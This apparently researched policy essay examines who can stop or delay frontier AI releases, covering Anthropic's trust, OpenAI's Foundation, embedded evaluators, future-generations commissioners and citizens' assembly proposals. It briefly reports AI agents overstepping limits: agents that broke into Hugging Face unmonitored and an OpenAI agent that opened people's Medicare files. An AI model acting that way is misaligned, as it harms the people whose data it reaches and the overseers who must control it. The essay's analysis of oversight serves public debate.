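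Suppose that a week before a launch, the trustees came to believe a new Claude model was too dangerous to release. They could not cancel the launch themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. They could advise the company's leaders to wait and, if the leaders refused, ask the four directors they had elected to order a delay. Those directors have duties to the company and do not have to obey. The trustees could then replace them, and a new majority could order the delay or dismiss the chief executive, whom the trust cannot dismiss directly (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*).

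This power is real, and the threat of using it might be enough. But it would be hard to exercise in a week, and the trustees would have to learn of the danger in time. The company's charter requires it to notify them before certain actions. One example, given by loops, is transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which is different from offering one to customers. Kahn says the trustees also advise on major decisions, so they presumably hear about important launches. Outsiders could not check this in October, because the trust's terms were still secret when Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) described the trust as an opaque body able to stop company decisions.

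A vacancy also left the trust without the board majority it had on paper. In early October only three of its four board seats were filled, because the trust had not replaced a director who resigned in May. The board therefore had six members, and loops explains that the chief executive breaks ties. If the trust's three directors had voted to delay a release and the other three had voted to go ahead, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would have decided.

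The founders may also be able to overrule the trust. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that they can if the employees join them (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). He expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to take over after that. The trust may therefore become more important over time, which suits its long-term purpose, but the founders will have made many of the release decisions by then.

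### The OpenAI Foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI started in 2015 as a charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the business. The Foundation's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, the Foundation received about 26% of the business, the sole right to appoint the business's directors and the power to remove them. The Foundation's own directors choose their successors, as the boards of many charities do.

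OpenAI had first planned to end the charity's control. It gave up that plan in May 2025 after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. The two attorneys general, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, could have gone to court to block the reorganization. They agreed not to oppose it on conditions that included these:

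- On safety and security, the directors of the business must consider only the mission and must disregard stockholders' profits.
- The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the Foundation. It can order extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model has passed the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has no seat on the board of the business but can attend its meetings and see the safety information its directors receive.
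- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, must have no seat on the board of the business.
- The attorneys general receive advance notice of major changes to how OpenAI governs itself.

Formally, this gives the Foundation more direct control over releases than Anthropic's trust has. Anthropic's trustees have to work through directors, whereas the OpenAI committee could have halted GPT-6 Astra by its own order. The committee also has a right to information through its chair.

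The weakness is that the two boards overlap. In October 2025 nearly all of the Foundation's directors were also directors of the business, and the conditions require only two who are not. A director who has approved the company's budget may have to disregard that budget when the Foundation discusses a dangerous model. Conscientious people can do this up to a point, but outsiders can't tell whether they have.

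### Does an attorney general act for people not yet born?

If the trustee of a family trust steals from it, the family can sue. A charity usually exists for an open-ended group, such as the sick of a city, whose members generally have no right to sue over how it is run. The attorney general can sue on their behalf, asking a court to stop directors from misusing the charity's assets or abandoning its purpose.

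Future people can belong to such a group. A hospital charity can last for centuries, and its directors are not allowed to spend everything on this year's patients. OpenAI's purpose covers all of humanity and has no cutoff date, so it is reasonable to include people born in 2090. An attorney general who enforces that purpose protects them much as Thompson's trustees would.

But attorneys general enforce the charity's purpose and do not take instructions from its beneficiaries. If OpenAI's directors honestly believed that an early release would benefit humanity, a judge would be reluctant to replace their view of what humanity needs with another. Directors also have wide discretion to weigh today's patients against later ones. The attorney general would have a much stronger case if directors had ignored safety altogether, or had put profit first after agreeing not to.

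The two officials had unusual leverage in 2025 because OpenAI wanted to reorganize without a court fight, but the company does not need their permission to release a model. They also answer to the voters of Delaware and California, who can vote them out for neglecting the charity. A family in Melbourne has as much claim to benefit from OpenAI's mission as those voters do, but cannot vote in either state.

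Charity law does not reach Anthropic in the same way, because no charity owns or controls it.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI have nothing comparable to the trust or the Foundation. Google's founders control its parent company, Alphabet, through shares with extra votes, and Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta the same way. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Google has its own safety rules and councils of its own employees that review its models.

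In 2020 Meta set up an Oversight Board, whose members come from many countries and can require Meta to restore or remove a particular post on Facebook or Instagram. This shows that a company can agree to obey outsiders on a defined matter, but Meta chose the matter and did not include the release of AI models.

xAI began in 2023 as a public benefit corporation and gave up that status the following year. The stock-market listing of its owner, SpaceX, in June 2026 concentrated power in Elon Musk, as The Straits Times observes. His case is a caution about all such structures, since a public purpose that owners adopt voluntarily can disappear when they change their minds. Anthropic has tried to prevent this. Reuters, in a report carried as The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, explains that its directors would have to follow the provisions on public benefit even if someone with no commitment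 to the mission got hold of the trust's share.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a company's AI systems. In September 2026, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed such evaluators as the first of three steps. The second was coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and the third was cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it.

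The outside testers of GPT-6 Astra examined particular capabilities before launch. An embedded evaluator could also watch training and internal use, where a company might otherwise discover a problem too late or keep quiet about it. An evaluator with that access in July might have noticed the agents that broke into Hugging Face, or at least asked why nobody was monitoring them.

The promise was still in place in late October, as Anthropic prepared for its listing. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as committing the company to go ahead with the evaluators but making any slowing of development depend on the rest of the industry. The evaluators would therefore work inside a company that, whatever they found, did not intend to slow down alone. The auditors under the White House accord are a separate arrangement.

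Giving evaluators access to a model can reveal dangers, but it does not give the people at risk a representative. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model has a 1% chance of enabling an attack on hospitals. That finding helps a patients' group if the company lets the evaluator publish it. But it does not settle whether 1% is too much, and the evaluator has no more authority than the company to answer that on the patients' behalf. Patients did not choose the evaluator, cannot give it instructions, and have no one to complain to if the report leaves them out. A representative would need the evaluator's information and a duty to argue the patients' case, and the company would have to respond.

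### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In 2023 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause developing more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced the policy and dropped this pledge. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while others continue, less careful developers may still release equally dangerous models, and the careful company loses its influence over them. The new policy also provides for regular risk reports and published safety plans, so outsiders may learn more than before about the risks Anthropic sees.

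They lost a promise, though. Under the old policy, someone who would never use Claude could point to a condition that did not depend on what OpenAI or Google was doing. The new condition depends on how far ahead Anthropic is, which outsiders are badly placed to judge and the company can't fully control. The people exposed to the risk had no say in the change, and without a contract with Anthropic they had nothing to enforce. California's SB 53 did not prevent the change either, since it lets companies revise their frameworks.

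The old policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the trust, so both had a chance to defend the pledge, but the company dropped it anyway. The trustees may have agreed with the reasoning, or objected and been overruled. Since they published no account of their advice, people who had relied on the pledge could not find out whether anyone had argued for keeping it.

### When guardians have used their power

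The best-known use of such power came in November 2023, when the directors of OpenAI's charity dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. The dismissal was not directly about a release. Almost all of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. The charity had full legal control of the company, but keeping Altman out would have meant losing most of the staff, on whom the company's value depended.

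One of those directors, Helen Toner, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's 2022 launch from Twitter. If so, the board could not have influenced the release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, created in 2024, partly remedies this because it reviews major models before launch and can hold them back.

Neither company's decision to hold back a model is good evidence that its oversight body works. Anthropic held back an early version of Claude in 2022, but the trust did not exist until the following year. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the Foundation's committee may have privately insisted on it, or management may have decided before the committee had to intervene. OpenAI's public explanation does not make clear which happened, and the difference matters to anyone hoping the committee will act next time.

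### Trustees or self-appointed guardians?

Trustees can act quickly. OpenAI's rollout of Astra came four weeks after its first warning about the model, and no worldwide consultation could have finished in that time. A handful of trustees can meet the same evening, read evidence that would be dangerous to publish and question the engineers who produced it. They can also develop expertise that most voters don't have time to acquire, although Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's trust looks more like a good governance body than one built for AI safety.

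The trustees' greatest advantage may be their insulation from investors. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with almost $70 billion due within 12 months. Executives with bills of that size have strong reasons to keep releasing models. Trustees with no stake in the company would lose no money by asking for another month of tests, and stockholders could not dismiss them for it at the next annual meeting.

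The same insulation also protects trustees from the people they are supposed to serve. Anthropic's four trustees have led a health charity, a security think tank, a central bank and a university's science division, all American. Someone who had lost a job to AI, or a nurse in Nairobi whose clinic depends on software that Claude could attack, might ask different questions. If the trustees overlooked those questions, nobody with that experience would be there to raise them, and outsiders could not vote the trustees out for the omission.

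A guardian who answers to nobody may still be better than no guardian. People not yet born cannot choose who represents them, so their lack of choice is not an objection to company trustees alone. It is a stronger objection in the case of living people, who could take part but whom the companies have left out.

Trustees could become more accountable without giving up their expertise or independence. They could publish their advice on major releases once it was safe, and explain publicly why they had accepted a risk. Affected people still could not dismiss them, but a hospital or a foreign government could see whether the trustees had considered the danger that worried it, and could challenge their reasons before the next model came out.

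## What have institutions for future generations achieved?

Several parliaments have created public offices to look after people not yet born. Like Anthropic's trustees, these officials are proxy representatives, but they work under a published law and answer to elected politicians. Israel and Hungary gave their offices strong powers and removed those powers within about five years. Finland and Wales started with weaker bodies, which still exist.

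| Institution | Mandate | Main powers | Independence | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel: Commission for Future Generations (2001–2006) | Laws in 12 policy areas, including science and technology | Comment on bills, propose bills, delay them | Chosen by a parliamentary committee; no recent role in politics | Parliament appointed no successor after the first term |
| Hungary: Commissioner for Future Generations (2008–2011) | The right to a healthy environment | Investigate complaints, go to court, call for a harmful activity to stop | Elected by parliament; no recent party membership | Became a deputy ombudsman with fewer powers |
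| Finland: Committee for the Future (since 1993) | Long-term issues and the effects of technology | Study, advise and report | 17 members of parliament from all parties | Still running |
| Wales: Future Generations Commissioner (since 2016) | Sustainable development in 55 public bodies | Advise, review and recommend | Ministers appoint and fund the commissioner | Still running; politicians want to review the law |

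### Israel's power to delay

The Knesset, Israel's parliament, set up its commission for future generations in 2001 under Shlomo Shoham. *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2024) reports that the law's explanatory notes mentioned possible harm from genetic engineering and other new technologies. Of the bodies covered in the paper, the commission came closest to having a mandate over catastrophic risks, and its remit would presumably have included a bill on AI.

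Shoham could give an opinion on any bill he thought would affect future generations, and could propose bills himself. Jones and colleagues credit him with an effective veto over legislation, while two academics who gave evidence to a Welsh parliamentary committee in 2025 described his power as an ability to delay it. Delay can have much the same effect as a veto, because a minister who needs a bill passed before a deadline may change it rather than wait for the commissioner's opinion.

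The commission most clearly failed to change the decision about its own survival. Shoham's five-year term ended in 2006, and the Knesset never replaced him. Members complained about the cost and said the commission had too much authority to interfere in their work. FDSD, a British foundation concerned with democracy and sustainable development, quotes one who objected that it had gone beyond supplying facts to "determining morally what is good and what is bad". That was a fair worry about an unelected official, although the Knesset had created the post to raise such questions.

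### Hungary's ombudsman

Hungary's parliament elected its first commissioner for future generations, the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp, in May 2008. According to CONVERGE, a European research project, he soon had about 40 staff. Anyone could complain to his office about a threat to the environment. The Solutions Journal reports 600 complaints in the first 14 months, during which the government also sent Fülöp 30 draft laws. He could take cases to court, where he often succeeded, and call for a halt to activities that damaged the environment.

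Fülöp told the journal he was particularly proud of his office's statement on a biomass power plant that developers wanted to build at Szerencs, near the Tokaj wine region. The case resembles a dispute over an AI release in that the plant was still a proposal when he examined it.

In 2011 Hungary's new governing party, Fidesz, adopted a constitution that merged the country's four ombudsmen into one office. From January 2012 the guardian of future generations was a deputy with a smaller budget and fewer powers. The same constitution gave the state more responsibilities towards later generations, but the guardian was now less able to hold it to them.

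The deputy has still had some influence. In 2018 parliament passed a bill to let people drill wells up to 80 metres deep without a permit. The deputy ombudsman, Gyula Bándi, could not block the bill himself, but his arguments against it reached people with the power to do so. The country's president referred it to the Constitutional Court, which struck it down, partly to protect later generations' water.

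### Finland's committee of insiders

Finland's Committee for the Future is made up of members of parliament. It chooses most of its own topics and responds to a report on the country's future that the prime minister commissions every four years. It has no special power to block bills. Jones and colleagues find that the government has tended to adopt the committee's responses, which suggests influence, though ministers may have intended to do some of those things anyway.

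In April 2021 the committee's members questioned GPT-3, then OpenAI's most capable language model, about poverty, work and technology. This was an imaginative way to learn about a new technology, but it could not affect the model's release, which OpenAI had begun the year before.

The committee has lasted for more than 30 years partly because other members of parliament do not see it as an outsider interfering in their work. Being part of parliament also limits its independence, since a committee made up mostly of government supporters will seldom try to embarrass the government. The Welsh commissioner nevertheless wants the Welsh Parliament, the Senedd, to set up a similar committee alongside his office.

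### Wales and the M4 motorway

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies to meet present needs without making it harder for later people to meet theirs. It covers 55 bodies, including the Welsh ministers, councils and health boards (Minnis, 2026, *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*). A commissioner, who serves for seven years, acts as a guardian of future generations' interests and checks how well these bodies meet their own objectives.

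The best-known test of the law was a plan for a 14-mile motorway around Newport, which would have crossed the protected wetlands of the Gwent Levels. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, argued that the road was a short-term answer to congestion and did not fit the Act. In its closing submission to the public inquiry, the Welsh Government called her suggestions "wholly unwarranted" (Clark, 2018, *Future Generations chief under fire for M4 relief road criticism*). The inquiry's inspector then concluded that the case for the road was compelling.

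In June 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected it anyway. Senedd Research's *Black route blocked* (2019) gives two reasons from his decision letter: the government could not afford the road, and he gave more weight than the inspector did to the damage it would do to the wetlands. He would have refused even if the money had been available. Howe praised it as a "brave decision".

It is uncertain how much credit she deserves. She got the result she wanted, and she had helped to make long-term damage a prominent part of the argument. But environmental groups had opposed the road for years, and its cost had risen to more than £1.5 billion. Ministers also did not adopt her view of the law. Later that month, Clark (2019) reported in *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act* that she had arranged a meeting with the government because she and the government still interpreted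 the law in fundamentally different ways.

Howe's influence on public purchasing is easier to trace. She reviewed how public bodies took the Act into account when they bought goods and services. In Senedd's *WQ98173* (2026), a written answer from March, a Welsh minister called the commissioner's work a leading factor in a 2023 law on socially responsible procurement. The government has an interest in praising a post that it created, but the minister did credit her work with helping to bring about a specific law.

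The law's weakness is enforcement. The commissioner's strongest power is a formal review under section 20 of the Act. Public bodies must cooperate, provide evidence and take reasonable steps to follow the recommendations, but the commissioner cannot force them to do so. Howe completed two such reviews in seven years. The current commissioner, Derek Walker, told a Senedd committee that the commissioner is "a promoter not an enforcer".

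The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026) found good practice in some places but little change across the whole system. Nobody had successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision. Walker's office had about £1.6 million a year to influence public services costing almost £30 billion, and a change in accounting rules had stopped it from saving money for reviews. The committee recommended that ministers consider letting the commissioner bring legal challenges, and that the Senedd eventually take over appointing the commissioner and funding the office.

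*Cymru Can* (2026), a July briefing from the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, reports that public bodies had adopted 22% of the 50 recommendations Walker made in 2025 and accepted another 30%. These are the office's own figures. Some of the measures, such as paying staff a living wage, also have supporters who care mainly about people alive today. Plaid Cymru, a Welsh party, has promised to review the Act and make its results easier to measure.

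### Do strong guardians get abolished?

Jones and colleagues conclude that politicians quickly abolish institutions that have real power over them, and that the ones they tolerate are too weak to protect future people. They therefore advise the United Kingdom to begin with a cross-party group of members of parliament that has no substantial powers.

This pattern rests on very few cases. In Hungary, Fidesz reorganized all the ombudsmen, so Fülöp's powers cannot fully explain what happened to his office. The Israeli commission was also expensive. In Wales, a weak office has survived for a decade, and a parliamentary committee now wants to strengthen it. This suggests that an institution can later gain powers it could not have had at the start.

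A guardian with power over AI releases would also make enemies outside politics. If one had delayed GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI could have lobbied to close the office, and hospitals waiting to use the model to find security flaws might have joined in. A guardian needs allies who are alive today because its main supporters are not yet born.

### The UN declaration and the EU strategy

At the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024, world leaders adopted the Declaration on Future Generations as an annex to the Pact for the Future. They promised to take future generations' interests into account in their policies and to review progress in 2028. The declaration covers people in every country, which no national commissioner can do, but it is not legally binding and gives nobody a right to complain if a government ignores it. It is separate from the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI.

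The UN has since created the post of special envoy for future generations, according to Business News Wales' *Wales Marks 10 Years of Future Generations Commissioner Role* (2026). An envoy can press governments to keep their promises, but neither the post nor the declaration gives anyone power over an AI company.

The European Union has gone further in making intergenerational fairness part of its administration. Glenn Micallef is the first European Commissioner responsible for it, and his portfolio also covers youth, culture and sport. In March 2026 the Commission adopted a strategy on intergenerational fairness, to which a panel of randomly selected citizens contributed. The European Commission's *Commission presents first ever Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (2026) describes the strategy as an effort to make long-term thinking a reflex in EU policy.

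The strategy's 15 main actions include a "youth check" on new policies, training in long-term thinking for officials, and an index comparing how well countries protect future generations. The index can embarrass a government that does badly, but the strategy is a "non-binding document" (Euronews, *European Commission presents intergenerational fairness strategy*, 2026). In JESC's *Intergenerational Fairness Strategy*, even the campaigners who had lobbied for the strategy called it a cautious first step. At its launch, Micallef and a colleague spoke of a chair for those not yet born or too young to speak for themselves. The chair is a reminder to officials and carries no power to vote or object.

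AI came up in discussion of the strategy mostly as a threat to young people's jobs. That concern is reasonable, but it is a different question from whether a company should release a model that might help someone disable a power grid.

### The German climate ruling

Courts can protect future generations without a special office. *Protecting Future People's Future* (Alemanno, 2024) cites a count of 81 constitutions, out of 196, that mention future generations. About 32 of the 81 impose a duty. Germany's constitution mentions future generations, and in March 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court used it to overturn part of the country's climate law.

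The people who brought the case included teenagers and young adults. They objected that the law set emission limits only up to 2030. The judges reasoned in four steps:

1. The constitution obliges the state to protect the climate, so Germany must eventually stop adding to global warming.
2. The country can emit only a limited amount of carbon dioxide before then. The judges used an estimate of 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020 onwards.
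3. The law would have allowed Germany to use up most of this amount by 2030.
4. The state would then have to impose drastic cuts. Since almost everything people do causes emissions, these would severely restrict how they could travel, work and heat their homes.

The young complainants would still be alive when the cuts came, so the law already threatened their own constitutional freedoms. The court said that people who do not yet exist have no fundamental rights in the present, although the state has a general duty to protect the conditions of life for them. Later generations benefit from the ruling because their interests overlap with those of people who were young in 2021.

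The judges gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to set out how emissions would be cut after 2030. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target for cutting emissions from 55% to 65% and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. No commissioner for future generations has produced a binding change on this scale.

People from Bangladesh and Nepal also brought complaints. The judges agreed to consider them, but left open whether the constitution gave Germany a duty to protect people in those countries, because they found that Germany would not have breached such a duty anyway. Alemanno goes further than the judges did, reading the ruling as acknowledging that Germany must take account of its policies' effects abroad.

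A 15-year-old who will probably still be alive in 2080 might bring a similar case about AI. She could argue that if her government lets companies release dangerous models now, it will later have to control them by severely restricting everyone's freedom. Her age may also help her case. Krajnyák (2023), in *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights*, observes that courts tend to be more receptive to climate claims when children or young people are among the plaintiffs.

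A teenager who used the German court's climate reasoning to challenge the release of an AI model would find her case harder to prove. Scientists can estimate how much carbon a country has left to emit, but nobody can calculate how many models can be released before people lose their freedom. The court also reviewed a law, not the conduct of a private company, so she would have to challenge a government for regulating OpenAI too little. By the time she won, the model might have been on sale for years.

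### Two experiments on leaving something for others

The record of real institutions cannot show what would have happened without them. Laboratory games can, though only for much simpler decisions.

In *Negotiating with the future* (2017), Kamijo and colleagues put people in groups of three. Each group chose between 3,600 yen and 2,700 yen, and its members divided the money among themselves. If they took the larger sum, the next group's options fell by 900 yen each, to 2,700 and 1,800. Taking the smaller sum left the next group as well off, and cost each person 300 yen if they divided the money equally.

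In some groups, the researchers asked one of the three members to speak for the groups that would come later. Of these groups, 60% chose the smaller sum over the larger one, compared with 28% of groups without a spokesperson. Having someone argue for later groups made a substantial difference, even without a veto.

Hauser and colleagues tested voting in *Cooperating with the future* (2014). Groups of five shared a pool of 100 units, and each person could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer, the pool refilled for the next group. If they took more, every later group got nothing. After each group there was an 80% chance that another would follow.

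When individuals decided for themselves, they almost always destroyed the pool, mainly because a minority took far too much. If four people each took a fair 10 units and the fifth took 20, the total of 60 was enough to destroy it. Other groups voted by each proposing an amount, and everyone received the median, the middle of the five proposals. These groups consistently preserved the pool. If the proposals were 10, 10, 10, 10 and 20, each person received 10 and the pool survived.

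Voting helps because three of the five people are enough to set a low median. If each person independently has a 70% chance of choosing 10 units and otherwise chooses 20, all five will choose 10 only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), but at least three will do so about 84% of the time, making the median 10. Voting also reassured people who were willing to hold back only if others did. It failed when it bound only three of the five, since the other two could still take as much as they liked.

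The two games suggest different remedies. Kamijo and colleagues gave later people a spokesperson, whereas Hauser and colleagues relied on the good will of a majority of those present. If most people are already willing to protect the future, a binding rule may protect it better than an advocate would.

Neither result applies directly to AI releases. The players knew exactly how their choice would affect the next group, but nobody knows how releasing a new model will affect future people. In the games, taking more money could only hurt later groups, while a release may bring them better medicine. The stakes were also small. Someone who gives up 300 yen for strangers might not give up billions of dollars of revenue, and a company's directors have investors to satisfy.

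The finding about partial voting is the most relevant to frontier AI, because it suggests that rules covering every developer would work better than restraint by a few. But the experiment cannot show how to get competing companies and countries to accept such rules.

### What would transfer to AI releases?

None of the four national bodies is known to have tried to stop, delay or set conditions on the release of a frontier model. Israel's closed long before such models existed, and Hungary's deals with the environment. Finland's committee put questions to GPT-3 but did not seek a say over it. The Welsh commissioner works on AI. According to Knowledge Hub's *Future Generations Commissioner for Wales* (2024), his strategy is about using AI fairly in areas such as healthcare and about the lack of digital skills in Wales. Those priorities are sensible for an office with authority only over Welsh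 public bodies.

Most of these institutions deal with governments, while private companies make the release decisions. The Welsh commissioner can tell a health board to think more carefully before it buys an AI system, but has no comparable power over the company that built it. Hungary's original commissioner, Fülöp, is a better precedent because he could act against private businesses that damaged the environment. An equivalent for AI would need a law imposing duties on developers. Jones and colleagues think Fülöp's interventions against private and government interests probably added to the pressure to weaken his office, so lawmakers should expect resistance.

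Secrecy would be a bigger problem for a guardian at an AI company than it was in these cases. Howe could criticize the motorway because the government had published its plans and the inquiry heard evidence in public. Residents can see a power station being built and complain about it. But OpenAI published only a summary of its safeguards report for Astra, and the people whose Medicare files an OpenAI agent opened did not know this had happened. Section 20 offers a partial solution, since it obliges public bodies to hand over evidence to the commissioner. A guardian with the same right could examine the full report but would have to keep the dangerous details confidential, so the public would have to take some of the guardian's conclusions on trust.

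The speed of releases is probably the greatest obstacle. Politicians had discussed a relief road around Newport since the early 1990s, and five years passed between the 2014 plan and Drakeford's decision. OpenAI rolled out Astra four weeks after its first warning about the model. A commissioner who completes two major reviews in seven years could not have kept up. A power of delay like Israel's, which resembles the temporary halt that Thompson would let trustees impose, could have allowed more time. Another 30 days would have roughly doubled the period, but the people Astra could have helped would have had to wait longer. A guardian without that power would do better to work on general rules, such as how much risk a company may accept, before any particular model is ready.

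A release can also affect people in other countries, where a national guardian normally has no powers. The Welsh Act includes a goal of being "globally responsible", but its commissioner speaks for future generations in Wales. A Finnish committee cannot order an American company to delay a release. Lawmakers could give that authority to an office in California or Washington, but American politicians would control its budget and could abolish it. A child in Nairobi would benefit only if the office's mandate expressly included people abroad, and she would have even less power to save the office than the Hungarians who complained to Fülöp had to save his.

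## What models of representation have been proposed for frontier AI?

The public offices that speak for future generations have little power over AI companies. Political theorists and AI researchers have proposed new bodies designed for AI. Most involve a *citizens' assembly*, a group of people chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations or decisions. Nobody has to campaign for a seat, and a large enough group will roughly resemble the population it comes from. Other researchers are testing AI agents that argue on people's behalf.

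### A global assembly as witness to a slowdown

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue that an assembly could help rival companies and governments slow down together. They wrote 11 days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace. They want the assembly to represent humanity's diversity and to be independent of AI companies and national governments.

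Landemore and Tang describe a race among American companies inside a race between the United States and China. The main argument against binding American rules is that China would win if American companies slowed down, so ending the race between the countries would remove the companies' best excuse for racing each other.

They compare both races to a *stag hunt*, a parable from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, and a hunter goes after a hare only when he stops trusting the others. The stag represents a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare represents the temporary lead a company or country gets by racing on.

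An example with invented numbers shows why trust matters so much here. Suppose each of two rivals gains 10 if both slow down, 4 if it races whatever the other does, and nothing if it slows down alone. If the other side has a chance *p* of slowing down, slowing down is worth 10*p* on average, which is better than racing when *p* is above 40%. Raising both sides' confidence above that level can therefore end the race without force. The same confidence in each rival achieves less when there are more rivals. If each of five rivals has an independent 80% chance of slowing down, all five will do so only about 33% of the time.

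The argument depends on how much a lead is worth. If racing against a rival who has slowed down is worth 12 instead of 4, racing is the better choice at every value of *p*, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. In that case, a witness who confirmed that the rival had stopped would make racing more attractive. Landemore and Tang reject this model because a lead in a dangerous technology could ruin the leader too.

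Public statements from the American and Chinese governments do not suggest that they agree on slowing AI development. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes President Trump's view that "whoever wins AI, wins". According to *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (Eunews, 2026), the White House adviser David Sacks told American companies they were free to slow down by themselves, and China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition". Such statements are partly bargaining positions, but neither government has said it would slow down if it trusted the other, and an assembly can give assurance only to governments that would.

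For those that would, Landemore and Tang think assurance requires verification and a witness all sides believe. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could do some of this verification. But the companies engage the evaluators and define the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival government has little reason to trust them. The assembly would serve as the witness by telling each side whether the others were keeping to the agreed pace. It would not approve or reject models in this role.

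Members of an assembly chosen by lot would need the evaluators' findings, because they could not inspect a training run themselves. They could question the evaluators and say publicly whether the answers were convincing. The assembly's national makeup could also cause distrust. In an assembly of 100 that matched the world's population, about four members would come from the United States and 17 from China. American officials might doubt that the Chinese members could speak freely, and Chinese officials might suspect that American companies had too much influence over the evidence.

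### A worldwide consultation in three tiers

A month earlier, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* had proposed a worldwide process for writing a constitution for AI, a short statement of what people want the technology to do and never do. Ideally, she would hold in-person assemblies in as many countries as possible over several years. Because there may not be time, she would start with a faster method and improve on its results.

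1. **AI interviews.** Companies would use their chatbots to ask people what they want from AI and who should govern it. ChatGPT and Meta AI each have about a billion monthly users, and Gemini has more than 900 million. AI models would turn the answers into an interim draft within months, with separate results for each region.
2. **Online discussion.** People would talk to each other in real time, with AI facilitators. They would test the draft and could replace parts of it.
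3. **Assemblies and referendums.** Local and national citizens' assemblies would discuss the main issues, with referendums where possible. A global assembly, convened by the United Nations, could then ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

The first tier would produce at least a draft if AI develops very quickly, and the better-founded tiers would take over if it develops more slowly.

Landemore acknowledges that the people who answered in the first tier might not represent humanity, and that the AI models summarizing their answers would not be neutral. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries. Some models were more secular or more individualist than any society in the survey. The companies would also control the models, so outsiders could find it hard to trace how an answer affected the text. She suggests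 having several models argue with each other, which would leave a record of the positions they took and abandoned.

She answers the charge of exclusion by arguing that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected them instead of discarding them. But the corrections took a very long time, and women had to fight for them. A farmer who has never used a chatbot would have to wait for the third tier, and companies might release several more generations of models before then.

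The finished text would have a status similar to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners could cite it, and those that ignored it might lose access to joint safety research or chip-sharing arrangements. Landemore concedes that states violate the Universal Declaration every day. A clause against models that can disable a power grid might influence a release, but most of what people told a chatbot would probably be about how AI should behave.

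### Citizens on or beside a company's board

Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have proposed placing a citizens' assembly on or beside an AI company's board. Of all the proposals, this would bring ordinary people closest to the release decision, though how close would depend largely on whether the assembly sat on the board or beside it.

Members with board seats could vote on a delay or on replacing the chief executive, but they would take on a director's duties to the company. An assembly separate from the board could argue only for outsiders, with whatever powers the company's charter or a law gave it. At Anthropic, where a trust already appoints most of the directors, the assembly could perhaps elect the trustees, who now choose their own successors. This would not by itself remove the founders' voting control.

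In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) draw on their experience as members of Meta's Oversight Board to propose an equivalent for AI that is protected from the company it supervises. They think this body should have members from different regions and cultures and be able to make decisions that bind the company. The company should also have to respond publicly to its non-binding recommendations, and should not be able to withdraw the body's funding. The body would judge the company by standards that managers can't change for convenience, such as human rights law, and would publish its decisions.

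Yoshino and Lemos naturally think well of their own institution, but the conditions they propose are sensible regardless. However, their condition that the body control its own membership would need changing. It keeps the company from picking the people who judge it, but it also lets members pick people like themselves. Choosing members by lot would prevent both.

### A council that chooses constitutions

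Companies already write documents, often called constitutions, that specify the values and rules their models should follow. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that 100 randomly selected Americans choose three such constitutions. A company would have to train its models on one of the three to qualify for federal contracts.

The council's members would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing on AI. They would choose among drafts from AI companies, research organizations and members of the public who had gathered at least 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing centre, would analyse the drafts and could reconvene the council if new capabilities made a draft inadequate. A company could refuse to take part, but it would lose the contracts. Frazier expects few to do so, and thinks other large customers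 would come to prefer approved models.

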